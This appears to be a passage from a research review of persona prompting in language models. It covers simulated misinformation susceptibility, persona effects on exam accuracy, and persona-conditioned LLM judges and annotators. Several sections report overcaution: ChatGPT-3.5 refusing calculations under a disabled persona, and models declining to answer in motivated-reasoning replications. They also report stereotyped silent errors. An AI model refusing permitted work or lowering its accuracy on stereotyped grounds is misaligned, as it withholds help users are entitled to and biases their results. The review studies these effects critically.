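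The characteristics are measured in different units, so their effect sizes are only roughly comparable, and the familiarity figures come from just six of the studies. The party difference in sensitivity is about a third of average sensitivity. The difference between recruitment platforms was larger, with participants from MTurk scoring 0.60 higher than those from Lucid, another online panel.

Party loyalty mainly made members of both parties more willing to believe headlines that favoured their own side. It did not clearly change how well they told true headlines from false ones.

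In *Truth Sensitivity and Partisan Bias in Responses to Misinformation*, Gawronski, Ng and Luke measured loyalty as the difference in threshold ($c$) between headlines that favour the other party and headlines that favour one's own. In their first experiment, 373 Democrats and Republicans read 60 headlines without sources, 15 for each combination of true or false and pro-Democrat or pro-Republican. Half the participants judged whether each headline was true, and the other half said whether they would share it.

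This partisan bias was large in both groups. Estimated from the published test statistics, it averaged about 1.2 standard deviations for judgements of truth and 0.9 for sharing (partial $\eta^2$ of 0.59 and 0.46). People were much less sensitive to the difference between true and false headlines when deciding what to share than when judging truth. Across four experiments with 2,423 people, sharing hardly depended on whether a headline was true. *Truth sensitivity has a surprisingly minor role in misinformation susceptibility, study suggests* (Dolan, 2023) reports that people shared fewer false headlines if they first had to judge each headline's accuracy.

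In the news-sharing experiment, Republican profiles shared true and false news at similar rates, and real people of both parties come close to doing the same. The Democratic profiles clearly favoured true news, so they may be less realistic. The tasks differed, though, because the models also saw article text that could hint at the verdict.

### How much the choice of headlines matters

Sultan and colleagues note that misinformation tends to favour Republican positions, while true news tends to favour Democratic ones. Their analysis includes both the reader's party and whether a headline suits it, so party loyalty alone shouldn't explain the whole gap between Republicans and Democrats.

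*Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news* addresses the problem more directly. Its larger headline set contained more false news favourable to Republicans, so the researchers repeated their analyses with a set balanced in this respect and still found that Democrats were better at telling true news from false.

Balancing the numbers doesn't make the headlines equally difficult to judge, however. The false headlines that favour Republicans might be more plausible than those that favour Democrats, or Republicans might have seen more of them before. Familiarity makes people much more likely to answer "true", so past exposure could produce part of the gap. Presentation also affects the results, since displaying the source raised sensitivity by 0.44 on average, and by more for Republicans than for Democrats.

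The party gap is therefore well established for the headlines psychologists have used, but its size varies, so there is no single figure a persona should reproduce. A fair test has to give the model the same headlines, in the same format, as the people it is compared with.

### Dark traits and belief in false news

According to Pratelli and Petrocchi (2025), in *Evaluating the Simulation of Human Personality-Driven Susceptibility to Misinformation with LLMs*, Peter and colleagues (2024) linked higher narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy to lower discernment, meaning a smaller difference between the accuracy ratings that people give to true and to false headlines.

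Jan Philipp Rudloff and Markus Appel found a similar association in a study of 668 people. Those who scored high on a general "dark factor" of selfishness distinguished less between true and false headlines, and the result was nearly the same whether or not the headlines suited their politics. Neuroscience News' *Dark Personality Traits Make People Susceptible to Fake News* presents this as a result about the Dark Triad, but the questionnaire measured the general factor, so it can't show which trait matters.

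Rudloff and Appel attribute the association to beliefs about knowledge. People with a high score were more likely to doubt that scientific findings differ from mere opinions, and people with those doubts were worse at telling true headlines from false ones. The data are correlational, so they don't prove that the doubts cause the poor judgement. A persona prompt might leave out such beliefs. A profile that describes a psychopath as bold and fearless doesn't include what the person thinks a fact is, so the model has to supply the connection between the traits and the beliefs itself.

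These studies asked people what they believed, while the dark profiles in the news-sharing experiment changed what models expected a user to share, so the model results neither confirm nor contradict the human ones. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) tested how 15 individual differences relate to truth sensitivity, acceptance threshold and bias towards one's own side. The same three measures would suit an experiment that gave identical headlines to people and to models with dark personas.

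In people, individual differences seem to affect sensitivity more than threshold. Most of the personal characteristics in the meta-analysis follow this pattern, and *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* reports only small associations between individual differences and response bias. In the moderation experiments, by contrast, political personas mostly changed how readily a model flagged a post and left its sensitivity much the same. Detecting hate speech is a different task from judging news, but a persona could easily match how often a group says yes without matching how well the group judges.

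### The same headlines rated by people and by GPT-4o

Pratelli and Petrocchi made the closest comparison between people and personas. They used a 2021 study by Calvillo and colleagues, in which 336 Americans completed a 30-item Big Five questionnaire and rated the accuracy of 24 political headlines from 1 to 4. Half the headlines were true, and equal numbers favoured liberals and conservatives. For each participant, Pratelli and Petrocchi gave a model that person's questionnaire answers and asked it to rate the same headlines.

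The study tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, both now old, at two temperatures and with two wordings of the questionnaire answers. The table compares people with GPT-4o under the four combinations of these settings. Each coefficient is the change in discernment for a one-point increase in a trait, from a regression that holds the other four traits constant.

| Trait | Correlation with discernment, people | Correlation, GPT-4o | Coefficient, people | Coefficient, GPT-4o |
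|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | −0.06 | 0.35 to 0.45 | −0.13 | −0.02 to 0.01 |
| Agreeableness | 0.19 | 0.41 to 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.12 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.12 | 0.55 to 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.08 to 0.12 |
| Negative emotionality (neuroticism) | −0.02 | −0.59 to −0.52 | 0.02 | −0.10 to −0.07 |
| Open-mindedness (openness) | 0.35 | 0.46 to 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.10 to 0.14 |

Agreeableness, conscientiousness and open-mindedness correlated with discernment in the same direction in GPT-4o as in people. Extraversion and negative emotionality had a strong correlation with discernment in GPT-4o but practically none in people.

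Pratelli and Petrocchi scored the match using cosine similarity, which compares the pattern of two lists of numbers regardless of their overall size. A perfect match scores 1. GPT-4o scored 0.87 to 0.90 on the three traits that had significant correlations in people, and 0.64 to 0.71 on all five traits.

A model could score about as well as GPT-4o by assuming that every socially desirable trait improves discernment equally. Its five correlations would all be the same size, with only the one for negative emotionality below zero, and it would score 0.92 on the three significant traits and 0.66 on all five. GPT-4o's own correlations are all of similar size, so it may have learned little more than that people with good qualities are good judges of news. Pratelli and Petrocchi cite evidence that language models favour socially desirable traits.

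Even where personas match people in the overall result, the judgements behind it can differ. More open-minded people rated false headlines as less accurate (a coefficient of −0.16) and true ones as slightly more accurate (0.08). More open-minded GPT-4o personas rated true headlines as more accurate (0.10 to 0.13) but rated false ones almost the same as less open-minded personas did. An open-minded persona would therefore be a poor guide to how open-minded people resist misinformation.

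Personas high in negative emotionality rated both true and false headlines as more accurate, especially the false ones. But in the news-sharing experiment, a neurotic profile reduced sharing in three of the four models, so a persona that rates headlines as more accurate may still share fewer of them.

Pratelli and Petrocchi also report that personality profiles changed the ratings of most headlines compared with a no-persona baseline. This evidence is weaker because they had only one baseline rating per headline and added random noise to create a spread around it, so the effect sizes depend on how much noise they added.

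### Averages, spread and individuals

GPT-4o's correlations are much larger than people's, but most of its regression coefficients are not. A correlation also depends on how much people with the same traits differ from one another, and personas with the same traits differed much less than people did.

The published figures allow a rough estimate for one GPT-4o version, with the lower temperature and the standard questionnaire format. The five traits together explain about 18% of the variance in people's discernment and 63% of the variance in the personas'. The personas' discernment scores were spread only about two-thirds as widely as people's, and the spread that the traits don't explain was less than half as wide as it was among people.

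The persona consisted of 30 questionnaire answers, while a real participant also has an education, a news diet and a mood that day. A model can therefore match a group's average judgement without matching how much its members' judgements vary. Even if it matches both, it can still be wrong about which individuals hold which views.

Suppose two equally large groups rate a headline. Their averages differ by $g$, and ratings within each group have a standard deviation of $s$. Group membership then explains this share of the total variance:

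$$\frac{g^2/4}{g^2/4 + s^2}.$$

| | Gap between groups ($g$) | Spread within groups ($s$) | Variance explained by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 1.5 | 10% |
| Model with narrow groups | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Model with an exaggerated gap | 2 | 1.5 | 31% |

The model with narrow groups has exactly the right averages, but it makes group membership look five times as important as it is. It would mislead anyone estimating how many members of one group agree with the other.

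Hu and Collier (2024) found that persona variables such as age, gender and education often explain less than 10% of the variance in people's subjective annotations, such as ratings of how toxic a comment is. A persona made from those variables can't recover the rest, however well the model plays it. Later work suggests that models exaggerate the influence of persona variables. In the survey comparison by Chen, Zhu and Zheng, for example, political views explained far more of the variation in the models' answers than in real people's.

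Even a correct group average is little help in predicting an individual. In the example, predicting the overall average for everybody gives a typical error of 1.58 points, and using the correct group averages reduces it only to 1.50. With the persona's exaggerated gap between groups, the error goes back up to 1.58, so the persona is no better than the overall average.

Most of the usual tests would not detect that failure. The model with the exaggerated gap gets the direction of the difference right, and its larger difference is more likely to be statistically significant than the real one. Its predictions also correlate with people's answers exactly as well as the correct averages do, because correlation ignores scale. The result looks realistic because it fits what readers already believe about the groups. To catch exaggeration, researchers have to compare both the size of the gap and the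 spread within each group with those of real people.

### Group trends without individual agreement

Borah, Mihalcea and Pérez-Rosas (2025) compared both demographic groups and individual answers in *Persuasion at Play*. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B with personas that were rural or urban, female or male, and young or old. Each persona read arguments for and against a rumour and decided whether it was true. People from the same groups did a similar task.

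The researchers conclude that demographic differences in the models closely reflect those in people. But on individual rumours, the correlation between a model's answers and people's was only 0.41 for GPT-3.5, 0.12 for Llama and 0.03 for Qwen. A model can be as accurate as people without giving the same answers. If a person and a model each judge 60% of rumours correctly but their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on only 52%.

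The group trends are also uncertain. Each demographic group contained only four people, two of whom were controls who saw no arguments. The people also read arguments written by a language model, while the personas read arguments written by people, so the two sets of accuracy scores don't measure quite the same thing.

Borah and colleagues report that men were more accurate than women. They describe younger people as more accurate in one passage and older people as more accurate in another. In the much larger meta-analysis, older people had higher sensitivity, and men and women did not reliably differ. Adding arguments might change these patterns, but this sample is too small to show that. The personas may have matched a few unrepresentative participants, or a stereotype that the researchers also found in some of the earlier literature.

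### When party differences are too small or reversed

Personas can also err in ways other than exaggeration. In *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds*, an early study, Chuang, Suresh and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and Vicuna-33B factual questions on which Democrats and Republicans tend to give different estimates, such as the unemployment rate under Barack Obama. They measured partisan bias as the difference between the two parties' average estimates, as a percentage of the true value. A positive number means the difference was in the same direction as in people.

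The average was 33 for people. For GPT-3.5, it was 5 when each persona had a detailed biography, such as that of a retired teacher from Portland who enjoys birdwatching. It was −25 when the prompt described only "a typical Democrat" or "a typical Republican", so the parties' estimates differed in the opposite direction from people's. GPT-3.5 gave these answers without written reasoning, but adding reasoning did not change the pattern.

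Both models are long out of date, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. They are still a useful warning about method, because changing the amount of biographical detail reversed the apparent effect of party in the same model.

### Motivated reasoning

A persona could match people's usual answers but respond differently from them when circumstances change. Pate and colleagues tested for this by replicating four studies of motivated reasoning. In one of the original studies, people gave their opinion of a 2007 energy law after learning which parties supported it. Those who expected to have to justify their party affiliation moved closer to their party's position, while those who expected to have to justify their opinion did not differ from the control group.

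The models did not closely reproduce such changes, and they also used arguments less consistently than people did. In two of the studies, participants rated the arguments for and against a policy. People's average support for the policy closely followed their ratings, with correlations of 0.79 and 0.90 across conditions. For the models, the correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.77 in one study and from 0.19 to 0.66 in the other.

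Many models also declined to answer. Only GPT-4o mini, o3-mini and Qwen2.5 7B gave enough answers for the researchers to analyse their opinions in all four studies. Asking the non-reasoning models to explain their answers made them respond far more often, but did not bring their opinions closer to people's.

The models in the main experiment didn't show party loyalty, which isn't surprising because they had no personas and so no assigned party. Pate and colleagues therefore ran an additional test with personas based on the original participants' demographics, including their party, ideology and interest in politics. The personas changed the models' answers, but the correlations with the human results were all below 0.24 and none was significant.

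That test covered only the study on fracking and carbon nanotubes, one of the four. Its participants read scientific information, sometimes with claims that politics had distorted the science, but did not learn which party supported the technology. The researchers did not test whether a Republican persona moves towards a policy on learning that Republicans support it. This matters because they cite earlier work in which models with assigned political identities showed human-like motivated reasoning.

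The cause of partisan bias in people is itself disputed. Gawronski told Dolan that his team had found very little evidence that wishful thinking causes it, and that overconfidence seemed a better explanation. If he is right, a persona that accepts whatever suits its party might reproduce people's answers for the wrong reason. To help show whether the resemblance goes beyond initial answers, researchers could give people and personas the same factual correction and compare how much each group's answers change.

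## Personas on questions with correct answers

A chemistry question has the same correct answer whoever attempts it, so researchers can score a model's answers under a persona without comparing them with real people's answers. If the persona's religion or disability has nothing to do with chemistry, the model should score the same as it does without a persona. In some early experiments, it scored far lower with the persona.

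### Social identities and reasoning

In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) assigned ChatGPT-3.5 each of 19 personas based on disability, religion, race, gender or politics. The model answered questions from 24 datasets covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine, law, ethics and programming. Most of the datasets came from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. For each persona and dataset, the researchers averaged the results of nine runs, three with each of three instructions to adopt the persona.

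When assigned the persona of a physically disabled person, the model scored 33% lower on average than with the persona of an able-bodied person. This is a relative drop, so a score of 60% would fall to about 40%. The gap was significant in 23 of the 24 datasets. The model did as well with a persona described only as "a human" as with no persona, so role-play in general didn't cause the drop.

When asked directly, the same model answered that disability does not affect mathematical ability. But when assigned a disabled persona, it sometimes declined to do a calculation and gave the disability as the reason. The instructions may have encouraged this, since they included "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona". However, nothing in the prompt stated that a disabled person knows less, so that assumption came from the model.

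Refusals made up 58% of the disabled persona's errors. If the able-bodied persona answered 60% of questions correctly, the disabled one would have got about 40% right, refused 35% and got 25% wrong. It would have been right on 62% of the questions it attempted, about the same as the able-bodied persona. Assuming 50% or 70% instead of 60% gives a similar result, so refusals could account for most of the average drop. This rough calculation doesn't rule out worse reasoning, because the model may have refused the hardest questions.

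Other personas made more silent errors, in which the model gives a wrong answer without mentioning the persona. For personas based on race, gender or politics, refusals made up less than 11% of errors. Gupta and colleagues also compared pairs of personas on only the questions that both had answered. In college mathematics, the Trump supporter still scored 39% lower than the Obama supporter. This is one of the more extreme results, and its exact size is unreliable because it comes from a single run on at most 99 questions. Silent errors are still more worrying than refusals, because a user can see a refusal.

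Telling the model not to refuse, to avoid stereotypes, or to treat the persona as no less competent than anyone else made little difference. Describing the persona as "a physically disabled historian" for history questions reduced the gap, which suggests that the model had been simulating a lack of knowledge.

The researchers repeated part of the experiment on other models. The differences between personas were larger in the November 2023 release of ChatGPT-3.5 than in the June release used for the main experiment. GPT-4-Turbo, the most capable model, was the least affected. Only five of 12 personas differed significantly from "a human", and the disability gap was much smaller.

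*Robust or Suggestible?* (2025) tested GPT-4o and a medical version of Llama 3 8B on drug-safety cases with 25 sociodemographic personas, which seem to describe the user instead of giving the model a role. Accuracy rose for many personas after the researchers removed cases in which the model gave the person's identity as its reason. This suggests GPT-4o could still make errors by citing an irrelevant identity, but the study doesn't directly retest the earlier disability result.

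### Expert roles on exam questions

People often begin a prompt with "You are an expert physicist" or a similar role, hoping for a better answer. In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) tested 162 roles, including relationships such as mother or friend and 112 occupations. Nine open models from the Flan-T5, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families answered 2,410 MMLU questions. No role did significantly better than the control prompt, which contained only the question, and some did worse. Roles that matched the question's subject did slightly better than other roles.

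Choosing the best role for each question after seeing the results raised accuracy considerably, but this doesn't show that assigning the right expert role would help. If a model had an independent 5% chance of answering a question correctly under each of 162 roles, it would almost certainly be right under at least one, even if the roles only added randomness. When Zheng and colleagues tried to predict the best role in advance, their methods often did no better than choosing at random.

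A more recent test used much longer prompts and harder questions. Kassis (2026), in *Scientific Agents*, gave Gemini 3.8 Flash professional profiles, typically about 2,500 words long, describing how a bioinformatician or neurologist works. The model answered 4,488 science questions under five system prompts. Averaged over nine sets of questions, it scored 0.6 percentage points lower with the matching profile than with "You are a helpful assistant" (95% interval for the difference: −1.5 to 0.2). On hard questions from SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test, its accuracy was 71.4% with the plain prompt and 72.2% with the profile, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

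The other three prompts made just as little difference. The profile scored 0.5 points below its own opening sentence used alone, 0.9 below a general guide to scientific rigour and 0.3 below the profile of an unrelated profession. The result goes against the interests of Kassis's employer, which makes the profiles.

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) found a clearer loss in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, a study of six models including Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. MMLU accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with the shortest expert persona and 66.3% with the longest. In one example from another test, Mistral correctly calculated the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice, but with a mathematics expert persona it gave nine as the number of outcomes that total less than 3, when there is only one.

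Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona improves a model's instruction-following at the expense of its recall of facts. They predict that personas will harm knowledge and logical reasoning but improve style, format and safety. Their results only partly fit this prediction, because expert personas lowered scores for mathematics and coding but raised the score in the "reasoning" category. The loss on MMLU may be specific to the models they tested, since much longer profiles had little effect on Gemini 3.8 Flash.

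An expert persona can make an answer look more expert without making it more accurate. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open-ended questions and Claude Haiku 4.5 rate each answer out of 5. With the best method of choosing an expert, the rating for depth rose from 3.64 to 3.92, while clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55. Accuracy was 4.05 without a persona and 4.01 with one.

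### Expertise, relevance and favourite colours

In the experiments on expert roles, a label such as "cardiologist" can convey a field, a level of education and a way of speaking. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) varied such details separately in *Principled Personas*. They tested nine open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on 21,575 questions from 27 tasks. Some personas were experts in the task's subject, some were experts in another subject, and others had only an education level, a name or a favourite colour.

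Personas with relevant expertise helped or made no significant difference in 78 to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. Accuracy rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points for each step towards a narrower speciality (such as from mathematics to abstract algebra), 0.7 for each additional level of education, and 0.2 for each step closer to the subject of the question. These effects are small, but they suggest that models adjust their performance to what a persona should know, which is useful for simulating respondents but unhelpful in an assistant.

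The worst name or colour significantly reduced accuracy in many tasks, although names and colours should have had no effect. The largest drop, for one model on one task, was almost 30 points. Looking only at the worst persona exaggerates the problem. If 12 names changed a score only by random amounts with a standard deviation of one point, the worst would still be about 1.6 points below the baseline on average.

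Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that irrelevant persona details such as names and colours lowered accuracy even when averaged over all the names and colours tested, so chance doesn't explain everything. Larger models were no more resistant to this effect. Telling models to ignore irrelevant details helped only those with at least 70 billion parameters. None of these personas had a disability, so the study doesn't show whether the accuracy gap for disabled personas persists.

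### ChatGPT and COVID-19 misinformation

Haupt and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Influence of Role-Playing Prompts on ChatGPT's Misinformation Detection Accuracy*, tested whether social identities affect judgements of real claims. They used the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, as Gupta and colleagues did in their main experiment, so the result applies to an early chatbot. The model judged 36 tweets about vaccines, masks and hydroxychloroquine, 12 of which contained misinformation. The 48 personas combined politics, education, religion, location and personality, and the model judged each tweet 30 times per persona, giving 51,840 answers.

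Without an assigned identity, GPT-3.5 flagged 68.1% of the misinformation tweets. With all five identities it flagged 29.3%, and with a political identity alone, 19.2%. The study describes this as a fall in accuracy, but these figures are hit rates, which exclude the 24 tweets that were not misinformation. The published false-alarm rates allow a fuller comparison.

| Prompt | Misinformation flagged | Other tweets flagged | All tweets judged correctly | $d'$ | $c$ |
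|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No identity | 68.1% | 7.6% | 84% | 1.90 | 0.48 |
| Five identities | 29.3% | 5.7% | 73% | 1.04 | 1.06 |
| Politics only | 19.2% | 0.9% | 72% | 1.50 | 1.62 |

Political identities made GPT-3.5 much less likely to call anything misinformation, which raised the threshold $c$. Sensitivity, $d'$, also seems to have fallen, but that estimate is less certain because it depends on 12 misinformation tweets that varied greatly in difficulty. False alarms were also so rare with these identities that a few more would change $d'$ considerably.

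The identity assigned to GPT-3.5 made surprisingly little difference. Conservative personas flagged 30.4% of the misinformation and liberal ones 28.1%. Narcissistic personas flagged more than empathetic ones (32.1% versus 26.4%), and personas with graduate degrees did no better than those with only a high school education. If the model had been imitating what each group knows or believes, these differences should have been larger, and some should have gone the other way.

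The model's explanations suggest that it applied a different standard for misinformation when given a political identity. Without an identity, it flagged the tweet "Btw hydroxychloroquine cures Covid" as misinformation in 28 of 30 runs, but it never did so as a liberal or a conservative. In one explanation, the liberal persona said that the claim was still under scientific debate and not deliberately deceptive. The prompt had defined misinformation as false information, "especially" if intended to deceive, but the persona treated intent as a requirement.

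The prompt also told the model to align its reasoning with its identity, an instruction that makes sense only if the prompt assigns one. Some of the change may therefore come from being told to reason as someone else, rather than from the particular identity. Haupt and colleagues could have tested this by using the same prompt with a persona described only as "a person".

### From a persona to a wrong answer

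A persona can lower a score in at least four ways, and each calls for a different control.

| Possible cause | Control |
|---|---|
| The model imitates ignorance it expects of the persona | A persona of similar length that differs in one attribute |
| The model refuses to answer | Separate counts of refusals, and scores on questions answered under both prompts |
| The model reasons for longer or more briefly | The same reasoning budget under every prompt |
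| Irrelevant text distracts the model | A neutral passage of equal length in the same place |

Gupta and colleagues' paired personas are a good test of whether a model is imitating the assigned character. "A physically-disabled person" and "an able-bodied person" are almost the same length, so extra text can't explain the gap in scores between them. A further check would be to keep the persona but tell the model to answer as accurately as it can, regardless of what the character would know. If the score recovered, that would show the model already had the knowledge.

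Missing answers can make a persona falsely appear to raise or lower accuracy. In Kassis's first run of SuperGPQA, technical faults at the model's provider stopped 27.9% of requests with the short baseline prompt, but only 1.2% of those with a professional profile. Counting failed requests as wrong answers would give the profile a lead of 17.6 percentage points, compared with 0.8 after retries.

The length of reasoning is harder to control, because a persona may itself cause longer answers. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on tasks from real conversations. Personas led to more unsupported details, such as invented statistics, but this effect disappeared after the researchers adjusted for answer length. The models probably added more of these details because their answers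 were longer.

Personas also made every model worse at following explicit rules, such as writing exactly eight sentences. The share of answers that met all the rules fell by 17 to 30 percentage points, and adjusting for length hardly changed this. If an exam marks badly formatted answers as wrong, its scores could therefore understate what a model knows. The risk may be modest for a rule about how to end the answer, since Ji and colleagues found smaller losses for rules about an answer's outer structure than for rules about its content.

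Adjusting for length afterwards can also hide a real effect. If a persona makes a model stop reasoning too early, comparing only answers of equal length hides the loss of accuracy the researcher wants to measure. It is better to report the ordinary scores first, then repeat the test with a fixed token budget.

A long persona prompt can also use up a fixed budget that the model needs for the task. Kassis also gave Gemini 60 bioinformatics problems to solve with software tools, running each three times per prompt. The solve rate was 56.7% with the plain prompt and 46.7% with a bioinformatician's profile. The software running the agent resent the long profile at every step, and 88 of the 180 attempts with the profile ran out of tokens or time, compared with 61 with the plain prompt. In the first run, attempts that finished succeeded about 88% of the time with either prompt. This suggests that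 the lower solve rate came more from a shortage of resources than from poorer reasoning, but the comparison is not conclusive because the prompt affects which attempts finish.

Testing whether a persona's extra text distracts the model requires a neutral passage, such as a description of how a bridge was built, that gives the model no identity. The nearest control in the science experiment was the profile of an unrelated profession, which was almost exactly as long as the matching one but still assigned a role. The general guide also assigned a role, because it begins by calling the model an experienced research scientist. Extra text can also help. In two models trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek's R1, Hu and colleagues found that almost any persona improved reasoning, coding and science scores, and that a matching expert was no better than a random one.

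With all these controls, a researcher could divide a loss among its causes. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly without a persona, 780 after a neutral passage, 775 as an able-bodied person and 700 as a disabled person. Of the 100 correct answers lost, the extra text accounts for 20, having any persona for another 5, and the disability for the remaining 75. If the model refuses 60 questions as a disabled person, 45 of which it answered correctly as an able-bodied person, refusals account for 45 of the 75 and wrong answers for the other 30.

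A difference of a few answers can be due to chance, so it needs repeated runs to confirm it. When Kassis ran the same 280 questions three times, the profile's lead over the baseline was 1.8, 0.0 and 0.4 percentage points, so a single run could have made a useless profile look slightly helpful.

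## What persona effects mean for evaluations run by models

A persona changes a model's answers on an exam, but it changes the measurement itself when the model grades answers, labels data or stands in for a survey participant. Any error then passes into the researcher's results, and how much harm it does depends on the task.

### Personas in LLM judges

Suppose a strict persona lowers every system's average score by half a point. The ranking stays the same, but some systems may now fall below a fixed pass mark, and the new scores aren't comparable with earlier ones given without the persona. If the persona lowers some systems' scores more than others', the ranking can change too. For instance, a model told to insist on evidence might mark down a chatbot that cites no sources and leave its competitors' scores unchanged.

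Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, measured such effects on a task where they could check every verdict. A judge received a question, a reference answer and another model's solution, and decided whether the solution was correct. The researchers ran five small open judges without a persona and under six persona prompts: strict, lenient, industry, logic, safety and helpfulness. Each configuration produced 64,824 verdicts. The judges had either ten tokens, enough for a single word, or up to 8,192 tokens for reasoning.

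| Judge and token limit | No persona | Strict | Lenient | Other four personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 10 tokens | 86.8% | 86.7% | 76.6% | 85.4 to 87.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8,192 tokens | 83.7% | 78.3% | 81.3% | 81.6 to 84.5% |
| Phi-4-mini, 8,192 tokens | 87.6% | 75.7% | 86.5% | 83.6 to 87.4% |
| Qwen3 4B, 10 tokens | 87.6% | 89.0% | 89.7% | 88.4 to 89.7% |
| Qwen3 14B, 10 tokens | 89.5% | 89.4% | 89.4% | 89.3 to 89.4% |
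| Phi-4 (14B), 10 tokens | 89.6% | 89.8% | 89.3% | 89.6 to 89.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell by 10.2 percentage points under the lenient persona, and Phi-4-mini's fell by 11.9 under the strict persona. The accuracy of the two judges with 14 billion parameters barely changed when they gave one-word verdicts. Reasoning made Phi-4 somewhat more sensitive, and its accuracy fell by 1.3 points under the lenient persona.

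Laddha and colleagues suggest that the lenient Llama accepted wrong answers because they were reasonable attempts, and that the strict Phi-4-mini treated correct answers as doubtful. Both would be changes in the threshold for accepting an answer, though accuracy alone can't confirm this.

A lenient judge also makes the systems it grades look more alike. Suppose one system solves 95% of problems and another 82%, and the judge accepts every right answer and half of the wrong ones. The measured success rates are then 97.5% and 91%, so a gap of 13 points shrinks to 6.5.

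The stronger judges may not be as stable on tasks that differ much from this one. Comparing a solution with a reference answer leaves little room for interpretation, and the researchers did not test the personas on open-ended scoring. Their strongest judges were also small models by 2026 standards.

Many judging tasks have no answer key. In *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation*, Mohtadi and Mackenzie (2026) had six models rate how relevant documents were to search queries, and used the ratings to rank search systems. They compared a standard prompt with five assessor roles, including a domain expert, an evidence checker and a deliberately unsuitable persona, such as a nightclub interior designer for a query about whether teachers should notify parents about state testing.

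Most ratings stayed close to those from the standard prompt, and the changes mainly reflected stricter or more lenient grading. The larger models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, ranked the search systems in much the same order under every role, while the smaller models' rankings varied more. Changes in rank were concentrated in certain kinds of system, especially those that use neural networks to order search results and those that retrieve documents to help write an answer. Rankings can therefore agree closely on average even when the systems a researcher cares about change position substantially.

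A model given the role of evidence checker may reasonably rate documents differently than it would under the standard prompt, because the role changes what counts as a good document. The two sets of ratings are therefore not interchangeable.

### Annotators and differences between groups

Researchers often use an annotator's labels to estimate how common something is, such as hate speech in two online communities. If the annotator flags a proportion $H$ of hateful posts and $F$ of harmless ones, and a proportion $q$ of a community's posts are hateful, the measured rate is

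$$m = Hq + F(1-q).$$

If $H$ and $F$ are the same in both communities, the measured difference between them is

$$m_1 - m_2 = (H-F)(q_1-q_2).$$

Suppose the true rates are 20% and 10%. An annotator with $H = 0.80$ and $F = 0.10$ reports 24% and 17%, a difference of 7 points. A persona that flags more readily, with $H = 0.90$ and $F = 0.35$, reports 46% and 40.5%, a difference of 5.5 points. Both overstate the rates and understate the true 10-point difference, by amounts that depend on the persona.

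A persona that makes a model treat the two communities differently can make it report a difference where none exists. Suppose 10% of posts in each community are hateful. If the model flags 80% of hateful posts in both, but 10% of harmless posts in one and 20% in the other, it will report that 17% and 26% of posts are hateful. Political personas are a particular risk because, in the moderation experiments, they shifted errors between missed hate and false alarms with little change in accuracy.

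Such errors can lead a study to a wrong conclusion. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) cites work by Baumann and colleagues, who replicated 37 annotation tasks with language models. Across the models and prompts they used, about 31% of hypothesis tests reached a wrong conclusion. That figure covers all choices of configuration, so it doesn't show how often a persona alone would cause the error.

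Giving a model a range of personas is also a poor substitute for using a range of human annotators. Mohtadi and Mackenzie cite several studies in which persona prompts failed to reproduce the diversity and inconsistency of real annotators.

### Simulated readers grading messages written for them

Simulated respondents can misrepresent which option people prefer, how strongly they prefer it and how groups differ. All three errors could affect an experiment published in March 2026, in which models both wrote persuasive messages and played the people receiving them.

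In *Enhancing Debunking Effectiveness through LLM-based Personality Adaptation*, Dell'Oglio, Bondielli and colleagues (2026) started from 933 false claims checked by the British organisation Full Fact. They defined 32 personality profiles by making each Big Five trait either high or low. For each profile, Qwen3 32B rewrote Full Fact's short verdict on every claim to persuade someone with those traits. Qwen3 32B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3 8B then took on the same 32 profiles and rated how persuasive the rewritten verdicts were, from 1 to 7.

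Each simulated reader rated four messages about a claim: the original verdict, a version written for the reader's own profile, one for a profile that differed in one trait, and one for a profile that differed in at least two. On average, messages written for the reader's own profile scored highest and the original verdicts lowest.

A model that writes a message for a persona and then rates it while playing that persona may rely on the same stereotype both times. When Qwen rewrote a Full Fact verdict correcting a misquotation of Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, about taking the vaccine, it began one extraverted profile's version with "Look, here's the deal". If Qwen associates extraverts with chatty language, it will write that way for an extravert and then prefer the result when playing one. The ratings would show that the message matched Qwen's idea of an extravert, even if real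 extraverts found it no more persuasive than the original.

Of the three readers, Qwen3 32B had written the messages, Qwen3 8B belonged to the same model family, and Llama came from a different one. If each test covered all 29,856 combinations of claim and profile, as the p-values suggest, the average preference for messages written for the reader's own profile over those written for other profiles was roughly 0.22 standard deviations for Qwen3 32B, 0.17 for Qwen3 8B and 0.08 for Llama, based on the published test statistics. The writer's preference was the strongest, which fits the shared-stereotype explanation but doesn't prove it, because Llama also gave higher scores in general.

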